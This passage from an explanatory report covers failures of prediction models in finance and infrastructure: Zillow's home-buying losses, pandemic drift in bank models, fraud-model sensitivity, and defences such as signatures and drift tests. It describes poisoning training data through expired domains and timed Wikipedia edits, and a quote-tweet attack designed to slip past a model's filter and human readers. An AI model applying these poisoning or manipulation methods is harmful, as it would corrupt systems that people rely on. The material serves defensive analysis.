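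The basic example assumes that owners know exactly what their houses are worth, care only about the price and can sell for full value elsewhere. It also leaves out fees, renovation and any change in price before resale. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of owners who sell | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example, errors of 5% | 50% | $16,000 |
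| Basic example, errors of 10% | 50% | $32,000 |
| Errors of 5%, company offers 5% less than its forecast | 16% | $10,500 |
| Errors of 5%, owners accept up to 5% less for a quick sale | 84% | $5,800 |
| Errors of 5%, owners' own estimates have separate errors of 5% | 50% | $11,300 |
| Errors of 5%, owners accept or refuse at random | 50% | $0 |

Lower offers alone do not solve the problem, because owners who insist on full value still sell only when the company overpays. The business can work only if some owners accept less in exchange for a quick and certain sale. If owners will accept 5 per cent less and the company offers 5 per cent below its forecast, it makes an average of about $4,000 per house before other costs with forecast errors of 5 per cent, but loses about $12,000 with errors of 10 per cent.

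Zillow's published figures suggest that its errors could easily have been that large. The Zestimate's median error was 2.65 per cent for houses listed for sale and 7.26 per cent for other houses. The second figure is probably more relevant, because owners who asked Zillow for an offer often had not listed their houses. If errors are normally distributed, half of them are smaller than about 0.67 standard deviations, so a median of 7.26 per cent implies a standard deviation of nearly 11 per cent. However, Zillow's analysts may have corrected some of these errors before making an offer, and the Zestimate estimated a house's current value, not its price after renovation.

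### Evidence of selection by sellers

Economists had described this weakness before Zillow Offers failed, in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022). A first version of the paper appeared in December 2020 and used data from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford's business school, where two of the researchers work. The researchers found that iBuyers earned a 5 per cent spread between buying and selling prices, and that a simple formula based on a house's features explained most of what they paid. iBuyers also preferred places where houses sell easily and automated valuations are accurate.

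Buchak and colleagues think that a quick offer doesn't account for features that owners know about but an algorithm has trouble capturing. For example, the algorithm's data may not include a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. An iBuyer could wait for an inspector's report, but that would reduce the speed that owners are paying for.

This is good evidence that iBuyers have to worry about selection, but it does not measure how much selection cost Zillow in 2021. Zillow's own results suggest that selection based on the details of individual houses was not the main cause of the collapse. That kind of selection should cost a similar amount each quarter. But Zillow (2021) reports that its profit on each house, before overheads, went from 5.76 per cent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. The company had aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even. Something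 must have made its offers too high for many houses at once.

### When all the offers are too high

Selection makes such a shared error more expensive, because the company buys more houses when its offers are too high. The next table again assumes that the company offers 5 per cent below its forecast, that owners will accept 5 per cent less than full value, and that errors for individual houses have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Now, however, the forecasts may also be too high or too low for every house.

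| Shared error | Houses bought per 1,000 offers | Average result per house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $4,000 gain | $2.0 million gain |
| 5% too low | 159 | $9,500 gain | $1.5 million gain |
| 5% too high | 841 | $5,800 loss | $4.8 million loss |

If the model is 5 per cent too low in one quarter and 5 per cent too high in the next, its errors average zero, but the company still loses $3.3 million on 2,000 offers. With no shared error, it would have gained $4 million.

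The same thing seems to have happened at Zillow. Investors who later sued the company say that it missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. Zillow then bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, when it was paying too much. There are three main explanations for the change.

### Slower price growth

American house prices rose throughout 2021, but more slowly after the early summer. A model trained on spring prices would have forecast that they would keep rising at the same rate. Suppose it forecast growth of 2 per cent a month for four months, but prices rose by only 1 per cent a month. A house worth $400,000 at the start would then sell for about $416,000 instead of the forecast $433,000. An offer based on that forecast would have been about $17,000 too high, even though prices were still rising.

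This would be drift, because the relation between past and future prices had changed since training. That explanation fits Zillow's statement on the earnings call that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. But Zillow has not published its forecasts for individual houses, so outsiders cannot check how much of the error came from the model. The company also had reason to prefer this explanation, because an unpredictable market reflects less badly on its managers than a decision to overpay.

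An early outside analysis only weakly supports any explanation. Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America had examined more than 300 houses that Zillow was selling. In Austin, Texas, the prices Zillow paid implied growth of 27 per cent a year since each house was last sold, whereas prices in the city had risen by an average of 6 per cent a year over five years. This comparison exaggerates how much Zillow overpaid, because houses last sold shortly before the boom would show rapid growth even at a fair price.

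### Raised offers

The investors say managers raised the offers on purpose. Their allegations appear in court rulings reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026), a US Supreme Court filing. By early 2021 Zillow was buying fewer houses than its competitors and started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Under the programme, purchasing managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7 per cent. Zillow's purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) also alleges that employees repeatedly warned that the company was overpaying.

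In the example above, raising every offer by 7 per cent would increase the share of owners who sell from 50 to 92 per cent and turn an average gain of $4,000 per house into a loss of about $11,000. But if the model's estimates had already been 7 per cent too low, the same increase would only have corrected them.

The dispute is mainly about why Zillow used the overlays and whether they were too large. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes manual adjustments meant to make the algorithms more accurate. This explanation is plausible for the spring, because even the investors say the model was underestimating price growth then. It is less convincing for the third quarter, when Zillow was already overpaying.

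The overlays and the slower growth may also have combined to make the forecasts less accurate. An increase that corrected a low forecast in May would have made a high forecast worse in August. PJM's holiday correction before Winter Storm Elliott similarly made its forecast less accurate.

To settle the question, someone would have to compare the algorithm's price, the final offer and the resale price for each house. Neither side has published such a comparison.

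### Delays in renovation and resale

Zillow also had trouble getting houses ready for sale. According to the investors, Project Ketchup reduced the amount of work Zillow gave contractors and the rates it paid them. Many contractors then took on less work or refused it, and unsold houses piled up. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials across the economy. Both explanations could be true, since contractors with plenty of other work are more likely to turn down a customer who pays less.

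The direct cost of waiting was less than a third of the write-down. In 2021, the costs of holding houses for sale, such as utilities, taxes and maintenance, were $62 million, and interest in the Homes segment was $64 million. Zillow would have paid much of this $126 million even without delays. Together, these costs rose from about $5,300 per house sold in 2020 to about $8,200 in 2021.

The delays probably did more damage by making the forecasts less accurate. If the model overestimates growth by 1 percentage point a month, Zillow overpays by about 3 per cent for a house that sells after three months and about 6 per cent for one that sells after six. Delays would have cost little if prices had risen faster than expected, so they worsened the overpayment but cannot explain it on their own.

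The most likely account combines all three explanations. Zillow raised its offers so that it could buy more houses, shortly before price growth slowed. Because of the delays, it still owned many of those houses when the error became clear. The overlays seem the most important explanation, because they would have increased both the price of each house and the number bought. But this depends on allegations that no court has tested at trial.

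### Opendoor and Offerpad

Opendoor and Offerpad, Zillow's main rivals, faced the same housing market in 2021 and kept buying houses after Zillow stopped. This suggests that it was still possible to run such a business that autumn. It is weaker evidence that their forecasts were better, because they had little other business and so had more reason to continue. Zillow could close its house-buying arm and remain a large company, since its main business, selling advertising and services to estate agents, earned $545 million before tax in 2021.

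Opendoor also suffered heavy losses in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and the housing market weakened, so its survival in 2021 doesn't show that it could reliably forecast prices several months ahead. A fair comparison would need each company's forecast errors for similar houses bought in the same month, and none of the three has published them.

### The investors' lawsuit

Zillow's shares fell by 32 per cent in two days in November 2021. Investors sued, saying executives had credited growth in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the overlays. In 2025 an appeals court allowed them to sue as a group. It noted that Zillow had claimed progress with its pricing models a few months before it closed the business because it could not forecast prices accurately. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, as KSL's *US Supreme Court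 won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reported.

Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The payment would be in cash, with insurance covering about $48 million, and Zillow did not admit wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

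The settlement is more than half the size of the write-down, but it resulted less directly from forecast error because the lawsuit was about what executives told investors. If they had openly described the overlays and the model's problems, Zillow would still have overpaid for the houses but might have avoided the lawsuit.

### Sellers and attackers

An owner who accepts a generous offer changes nothing in the model or its data, so there is no breach of integrity. The effect on the company can still resemble a targeted attack, because the errors benefit the seller. The owner only needs to know roughly what the house is worth, not how the model works or even that one exists.

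*iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, points out that iBuyers rely on sellers to describe their own houses, because a quick sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection. A seller who deliberately leaves a leaking roof off the form is carrying out a simple kind of input manipulation, though forgetting to mention the roof causes the same error.

Securing its data would not have protected Zillow from owners who simply accepted good offers and rejected bad ones. A company in this position can detect such selection by tracking the houses it failed to buy. Many of these later sell to other buyers, and in much of the United States the sale price becomes public. If rejected offers are mostly below the eventual sale price and accepted offers are mostly above it, owners are accepting the offers that the model set too high. The company can then lower its offers or inspect houses more carefully before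 buying.

Sale prices may not be an independent check, however, when buyers and sellers have seen the model's estimate. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models this problem theoretically and uses changes to the Zestimate to measure how much people rely on it. If a house is worth $400,000 but a website values it at $420,000, a buyer might agree to pay $410,000. The website's error then appears to be $10,000 instead of $20,000, and the inflated price becomes training data for the next version. Tests on new sales make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, so it assigns too much confidence to its estimates.

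## Credit, fraud and trading models under changed or false data

Banks and trading firms can lose money on inaccurate predictions, as Zillow did. Lenders use models to estimate the chance that a borrower will stop paying, and trading firms use them to estimate how a share price will change. These estimates can go wrong because the economy has changed or because someone has planted false news. Financial firms also lend to one another and trade in the same markets, so when many of them make the same mistake at once, the losses can reach people who never relied on the models.

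### Bank models in the pandemic

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the Covid-19 pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, 17 of them British, whose assets made up about 88 per cent of all UK bank assets. Around 35 per cent, or about nine banks, said their models were performing worse.

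The survey shows that the problem was common among large lenders, but not how serious it was. Banks could describe the effect only as small or large, and Bholat and colleagues warn that the answers do not show how the problem affected the banks' finances. The question also covered all of a bank's models together, so an answer might refer to lending models, fraud models or both. By August, a loan made in the spring had hardly had time to go bad, so some banks may not yet have known that their models were wrong.

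Bholat and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment, and to mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower pay less or nothing for a while. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. A later Bank of England post on the same survey, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), adds that nobody could have forecast the downturn from economic data or past predictors alone.

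### How payment holidays and state support misled the models

A missed payment is normally one of the clearest signs that a borrower is in financial trouble. During the pandemic, British lenders offered payment holidays and did not record them as missed payments, so this sign was absent from the data for many borrowers who were still in trouble.

Suppose that 950 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers are up to date with their payments and 2 per cent of them will default, while the other 50 have missed payments and 40 per cent of them will default. A model trained on these rates predicts 39 defaults, 19 from the first group and 20 from the second. During the pandemic, the 50 borrowers who had missed payments take payment holidays, and the records list all 1,000 as up to date. The model now predicts only 20 defaults. If the payment holidays only delay the defaults, 39 people still default, and the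 lender has set aside about half the money it needs.

Wage support caused the opposite error. The British government paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees who had no work to do. If 10 per cent of borrowers who stopped working used to default, but only 3 per cent do when the state replaces most of their pay, a model trained on the earlier data overestimates their risk more than threefold. The lender then turns away people who would have repaid.

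Both errors come from concept drift, a change in P(Y | X). They could partly cancel out in a bank's total, so the model could predict about the right number of defaults while overestimating the risk of some borrowers and underestimating that of others.

Retraining on data from 2020 would have solved the problem only briefly. The model would have learned that stopping work does little harm, which was true only while the support lasted. A hospital has the same problem if it retrains a sepsis model on patients whom early treatment has saved.

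Banks did not assess the risk of loans made under the Bounce Back Loan Scheme. The government guaranteed these loans in full, and borrowers did not have to pass a credit check. Businesses had made more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. Losses on these loans resulted from a decision to lend quickly, so they don't measure the accuracy of the banks' models. But the scheme left banks with many borrowers they had never assessed, and Bholat and colleagues report that banks were using machine learning to work out afterwards which loans were the riskiest.

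### Recent evidence on lending models

Official publications since 2025 contain more evidence of what lending models can do than of how quickly they lose accuracy. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It warns that models trained on historical data may do badly in new market conditions, but does not estimate how often this happens.

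A large regional bank reportedly uses machine learning to monitor its loans to small and medium-sized businesses. In 2022 the bank identified more than 95 per cent of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. It then offered help, such as a new repayment schedule, and more than 80 per cent of the borrowers it had identified as at risk avoided default.

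As with sepsis alerts that lead to treatment, nobody can tell from the second figure how many borrowers the help saved and how many were never in danger. The results also cover only one year, so they don't measure drift.

### What a small fall in sensitivity costs

The cost of a less accurate fraud model is easier to calculate. If criminals attempt fraud worth V pounds a year and the model blocks a share s of it, the bank and its customers lose

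loss = V × (1 − s)

Here s is the model's sensitivity, measured by value. The table assumes that V is £500 million and that sensitivity falls by 2 percentage points.

| Sensitivity | Loss before the fall | Loss after the fall | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | £100 million | £110 million | 10% |
| 90% to 88% | £50 million | £60 million | 20% |
| 98% to 96% | £10 million | £20 million | 100% |

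The two-point fall in sensitivity always costs a bank another £10 million, but if the bank's model was very good, its losses double from £10 million to £20 million. Someone who reads only that sensitivity fell from 98 to 96 per cent could easily think that little has changed.

The bank can recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold at which the model blocks a payment, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose the bank handles a billion genuine payments a year and has to block an extra 0.1 per cent of them, or a million, to get back to its old sensitivity. If each one costs £5 in staff time and lost business, the bank spends £5 million to avoid losing £10 million. This is worth doing, but the bank still bears a cost equal to half the original loss, and customers have had a million genuine payments refused.

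The £10 million figure also leaves out how criminals react. They look for the kinds of payments that get through and make more of them, so V can rise after s falls.

It can be hard to tell drift from an attack on a fraud model because criminals adapt. A thief who learns that the bank checks payments above £500 and spends £490 is deliberately shaping the model's inputs. A customer who starts shopping online during a lockdown changes them unintentionally, but the model may misjudge both people. In either case, a bank that finds the model's accuracy falling has to retrain it or write new rules.

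The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that built an AI system to find new patterns of fraud and propose rules to block them, which staff approve or reject. The system helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20 per cent lower than a year earlier, though other causes, such as fewer attempts, may have contributed. The need to rewrite so many rules suggests that a fraud model would soon lose accuracy if it were not updated.

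### The false report of explosions at the White House

Thieves who adapt to a fraud model must hide their own payments from it, but someone who wants to mislead trading models can publish a false statement that thousands of firms will read.

Just after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 145 points, or 1 per cent. The agency and the White House said the report was false, and prices recovered within a few more minutes. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

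At the lowest point, the companies in the broader S&P 500 index were worth roughly $136 billion less than before the post. Most shareholders did nothing during those minutes and lost nothing, although this figure is often given as the cost of the hoax. Investors who sold at the lower prices lost money to those who bought from them. If they sold $2 billion of shares at prices averaging half a per cent too low, they lost $10 million to the buyers. Some sellers may have lost money without having read the post, because they had standing instructions with their brokers to sell if the price fell to a certain level.

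Many people blamed the fall on trading programs that scan news and social media for alarming words and sell automatically. This is plausible because such programs existed in 2013, but the sellers can't be identified from prices alone. Three minutes is long enough for a human trader to read a post from a trusted agency and sell. Programs that don't use news could also have deepened the fall by selling because prices were dropping or by withdrawing their offers to buy. Working out how much each contributed would require matching each order to the person or program behind it, and no such breakdown appears to be public.

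The attack manipulated input data, like the simulated attack on Swiss demand forecasts, but it was much easier to detect because anyone could check the information by calling the White House.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that AI-generated disinformation could set off sudden market crashes or bank runs, and suggests that authorities count such cases. The hackers of 2013 didn't need AI, because one sentence from a trusted account was enough. AI makes false text and pictures easier to produce, but it does not by itself give the person who made them access to a source that traders trust.

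### Altered posts and stock predictions

An attacker may not need a famous account if a model uses ordinary posts as input. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) describes an attack on models that predict share prices from tweets. The attacker can only publish a slightly altered copy of a genuine tweet as a quote tweet, which displays the original together with the new text, and cannot change or delete anyone's tweets.

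In the example, the original message announced that the mining company BHP would split off some of its assets, with details to be "filled in" on Tuesday. The copy had "exercised in" instead. After the copy was added to the model's input, the share price prediction changed from positive to negative.

The attack is designed to get past both the model's relevance filter and human readers. The copy resembles a message the filter has already accepted, so the filter should accept it too. It also makes no false claim that a reader or moderator would object to. "Exercised in" is not good English, but most people would take it for a typing error and ignore it. The result is worrying because the word should not affect a sensible model's prediction either.

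The paper also reports losses in a simulation of trading on the manipulated predictions. These losses depend heavily on how the simulated investor trades. Suppose a share moves up or down by 1 per cent a day and a model predicts the direction correctly 55 per cent of the time. An investor who follows the model gains an average of 0.10 per cent a day. If an attacker reverses one prediction in ten, chosen at random, accuracy falls to 54 per cent and the average gain to 0.08 per cent a day.

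If trading costs are 0.09 per cent a day, reversing the predictions turns the investor's small profit into a small loss. The change seems minor because a prediction only slightly better than guessing becomes only slightly worse than guessing when reversed. A simulation that ignored trading costs, or let the investor bet everything on one prediction, would give a very different figure for the same attack.

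An attacker could gain more by trading ahead of the model. If he knew that his post would make a large fund sell, he could sell first and buy the shares back more cheaply. He would need to know which posts the fund collects and roughly how its model works, and the fund would have to be large enough for its sales to move the price. One misled fund would probably have no visible effect on the share price of a company as big as BHP, but it might make a small company's shares fall sharply.

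Newer tools could make such attacks more useful to attackers. According to the Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation, trading firms are exploring AI agents that scan the news, produce trading signals and prepare orders, but there is little evidence that firms let generative AI trade entirely on its own. A person who approves each order might stop an absurd one, but a trader who sees only a signal to sell, and not the post behind it, is unlikely to notice that a word in the post was changed.

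### When many firms make the same error

A mistake by one lender does limited damage if other lenders are right, or wrong in different ways. The following formula shows how much protection these differences give. If each of n lenders makes an error of typical size σ in estimating the share of borrowers who will default, and ρ is the correlation between any two lenders' errors, the typical error of the average estimate is

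σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose σ is 2 percentage points. If ten lenders make unrelated errors, their average is typically wrong by about 0.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically wrong by about 1.5 points. Increasing the number of lenders to 100 reduces the first figure to 0.2 but the second only to 1.4, because averaging does not remove the error that the lenders share.

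When lenders share a model, a borrower wrongly refused by one can be refused by all of them. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants, and their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and so make the same errors, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000.

Sharing a model can also prevent some losses. If each lender wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad applicants, and the lenders' errors are unrelated, a bad applicant who tries three lenders has a 27 per cent chance of getting a loan from at least one. If all three use the same model, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Sharing is therefore most dangerous when the model is wrong about a whole class of loans, because every lender then makes too many of them.

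The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which many firms build their models from the same open-source components or data, and an unnoticed flaw leads all of them to misjudge certain risks and charge too little for some loans. When the loans go bad, several important banks lose money at the same time and lend less to everyone else. The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively underestimated the risk of debt. That crisis shows how much damage a shared error can do, and that such errors can arise in finance without modern AI.

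In trading, a shared error can move prices through forced sales. Suppose five funds follow similar models and each buys $10 billion of the same bond, $9 billion of it with borrowed money. Their lenders let them hold bonds worth up to ten times their capital. If the bond's price falls by 2 per cent, each fund's capital drops from $1 billion to $0.8 billion. Each fund can then hold only $8 billion of bonds, so it has to sell $1.8 billion of its remaining $9.8 billion.

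If a sale of that size lowers the price by 0.2 per cent, five such sales lower it by 1 per cent. Each fund then loses another $80 million on the bonds it has kept and must sell again. If the five had owned different bonds, each would have lost only $16 million at this stage. No fund was reckless by its own rules, but the Bank of England notes that firms may not take the combined effect of their sales into account.

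### Official assessments since 2025

Neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Stability Board claims that shared AI models have already caused a crisis. The Board wrote in October 2025 that there was "still little empirical evidence" that correlations caused by AI affect markets. Its survey of financial authorities received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few of these authorities collected any data on the question, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

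It cites as evidence a 2024 working paper which found that trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with interruptions to ChatGPT. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for its absence to be noticeable, but it does not show that ChatGPT leads them to make the same trades.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for their main decisions about lending, insurance or trading. Firms held back largely because they could not explain or predict such systems well enough, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The Committee expected the risk to grow as the technology improved.

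That finding covers complex neural networks, generative AI and AI agents, but not older methods such as collections of decision trees. Some banks already use these older methods to score and price loans, and trading firms use them to improve their predictions, so a shared flaw in them could cause harm even without AI agents.

The Bank has since become more concerned with agents that trade. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports a letter in which deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She said its tests would focus on herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike, making a sell-off worse.

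In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets of AI agents and find out which design features cause herding. Breeden also raises the possibility of a kill switch that would stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse.

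In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its assessment that month, the Committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

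### Do firms' models differ enough?

The main reply to these warnings is that firms differ in what they own and what they want. A pension fund and a high-frequency trader could use the same language model and still take opposite sides of a trade. The Bank of England accepted part of this argument in its 2025 assessment. It cited the Financial Stability Board's view that AI could reduce correlations by helping investment managers tailor portfolios to each client, and added that better risk management could make forced sales less likely. The wide choice of open-source models might also keep a few suppliers from dominating.

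The number of firms using a model is a poor measure of danger, although the Financial Stability Board proposes counting them for lack of a better one. Two banks that train the same software on different customers will get different scores, just as power grids that shared a forecasting supplier still got different forecasts. The danger depends on whether the firms' errors are related, which outsiders cannot tell from a list of suppliers. The firms may not know either. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank, about half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

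In the pandemic survey, about two-thirds of the banks did not report that their models were performing worse, so even a shock to the whole economy did not affect every bank in the same way. But about nine banks did report it, and they did not need to share a supplier for that to happen, because there had been no earlier lockdown with payment holidays and state-paid wages to train their models on. Grid operators with different suppliers went wrong at the same time in Winter Storm Elliott for a similar reason.

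## Technical defences for data and model integrity

Most of the failures described so far came from drift, poisoned training data, manipulated inputs or broken data feeds, and most technical defences work against only one or two of these. A digital signature can expose a falsified weather file but does not help when a winter is colder than any in the training data. Retraining can correct drift, but it also gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. An operator therefore needs several defences and a plan for when they fail.

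### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A bank that stored the hash of its training data last month can compute it again today to check whether the data has changed.

Data sent between organisations needs a digital signature as well as a hash, because an attacker who alters the file can replace the hash too. The sender signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that sender and that file. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

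An append-only log keeps the history of the data. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

h(t) = H(record(t), h(t−1))

Here H is the hash function. If somebody changes record 40 in a log of 100, the hashes from 40 onwards no longer match the copies that other people hold. An attacker who controlled the only copy could recompute those hashes, so at least one copy has to be out of the attacker's reach.

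NSA and its partner agencies recommend all three in their joint sheet of May 2025. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who later revises it signs the new version. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database. The sheet includes no test results, but hashes and signatures are old and well-understood tools. The weak point is usually key management.

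In the simulated attack on Swiss demand forecasts, the attacker changed the temperatures in transit. Digital signatures would have stopped this if the weather service had signed its forecasts and the grid operator had checked the signatures. They would also expose a CT scan altered between the scanner and the archive. They would not help if the attacker broke into the weather service and signed false forecasts with its key. Forecast suppliers are a plausible target. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major American provider of demand forecasts.

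A signature also does not show that a reading was accurate when it was signed. If someone did heat the sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, a station that signed its readings would have signed the false temperature, and every later check of the signature would have passed. Similarly, the joint sheet says that content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and who edited it, help people judge whether a file is authentic but do not establish that its content is true.

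Signatures also do not address drift. PJM's demand records from 2019 to 2022 could have been authentic and still have covered no cold as severe as Winter Storm Elliott's.

### Training data from the web

Signatures are hardest to use for data from the public web, which developers collect from millions of sites they do not control. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60.

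Whoever compiles a list of web-hosted training data can publish a hash of each item, so that developers can discard any download that no longer matches. This also removes some harmless items, because honest site owners edit their pages too.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its articles twice a month, at known times. An attacker can insert a false statement just before an article is copied, and the copy will keep it even if a volunteer removes it from the site an hour later. The joint sheet cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Copying the articles in random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them, would make this harder. Both measures depend on reviewers recognising false edits.

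Hashes cannot verify a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest keeping an item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them. This rule may lead a developer to discard a correct new drug warning that only one regulator has published, and to keep a false claim that thousands of people have copied.

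Later research has weakened one of the sheet's recommendations, which is to add more clean data so that the good examples outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poisoned ones. Five months after the sheet, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor, though it may still help against false claims that the clean text contradicts.

### Checks on live inputs

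The simplest check on live data is a plausibility limit. A program holds back any value that falls outside a set range, or that changes too fast, until someone has looked at it. A limit of 3°C in 12 minutes would have caught the 5°C jump at Charles de Gaulle airport.

Limits based on past records can also reject accurate readings. During Winter Storm Elliott, the temperature in parts of PJM's region fell faster than it ever had in the records. A program that discarded any drop faster than the record would have deleted accurate readings in the hours when they mattered most. Sending such readings to a person for review is safer than deleting them.

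Operators can also compare independent sources. Suppose that two weather services' temperature forecasts for the same city and hour typically differ by 1.5°C, and that the operator investigates any difference above 4.5°C, three times the typical difference. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 0.3 per cent of comparisons produce false alarms. An attacker who shifts one forecast by 2.2°C, the limit in the Swiss experiment, sets off the alarm only about 6 per cent of the time, because the shift is well within the normal range of differences between the forecasts.

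The operator does better by judging many comparisons together. The average squared difference is normally 2.25 (1.5²). If the attacker shifts every value by 2.2°C, some up and some down, it rises to about 7.1. With ten unrelated comparisons, chance alone would almost never produce such a rise. But if each shift is only 1°F (0.56°C), the average rises to just 2.56, and the operator would need nearly a thousand unrelated comparisons to match the confidence of the three-times rule. In the Swiss experiment, shifts that small still caused large forecast errors in some hours.

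Small manipulations are generally hard to detect because a model may respond strongly to a pattern that is tiny compared with ordinary noise, as with the altered weather data that statistical checks almost always missed. Checking the output instead, as the knowledge-graph screen does for medical answers, avoids this problem only if the operator has an independent source of correct answers.

Suppliers can also limit access to their models. Some attacks on demand forecasts, including one version of the attack described by Chao and colleagues, depend on submitting inputs to the model and seeing its forecasts. Restricting the number of queries and watching for customers who send many nearly identical ones would slow such attacks, but would not hinder an attacker who already had a copy of the model.

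### Two tests for changed inputs

Drift monitoring compares recent inputs with the training data. A common measure, long used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of training cases in bin i, aᵢ is the share of recent cases, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every term is zero or positive, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The table shows a worked example of the index for a hospital whose patients have become older.

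| Age | Training share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent/training) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 50 to 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Over 70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this hospital's index is just below the upper threshold. The index also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

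The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of cases with a value of x or less, and finds the largest gap between the old and new distributions:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_training(x)|

In the example, 50 per cent of training patients and 30 per cent of recent patients are under 50, and 80 and 60 per cent are 70 or younger, so D is at least 0.2. To decide whether chance could explain the gap, the analyst compares it with

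1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of old and new cases. A gap larger than this would arise by chance less than about 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 training patients and 25 recent ones the limit is 0.27, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. With 500 recent patients the limit is 0.06, and the gap is clear.

With a million cases in each sample, the limit falls to 0.002, and the test will detect differences too small to matter. It makes sense to look at both the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because the PSI measures the size of a change and the test measures how unlikely it would be by chance.

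### When changed inputs mean lost accuracy

In the hospital example, the PSI is 0.24 whether or not the model's overall error rate has risen. If the model misjudges 10 per cent of patients in every age group, the overall rate stays at 10 per cent whatever the mix of ages. If it misjudges 5 per cent of those under 50, 10 per cent of those aged 50 to 70 and 20 per cent of those over 70, the overall rate rises from 9.5 to 12.5 per cent.

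The opposite failure is worse, because concept drift, such as the effect of new solar panels on demand, can leave the inputs looking normal.

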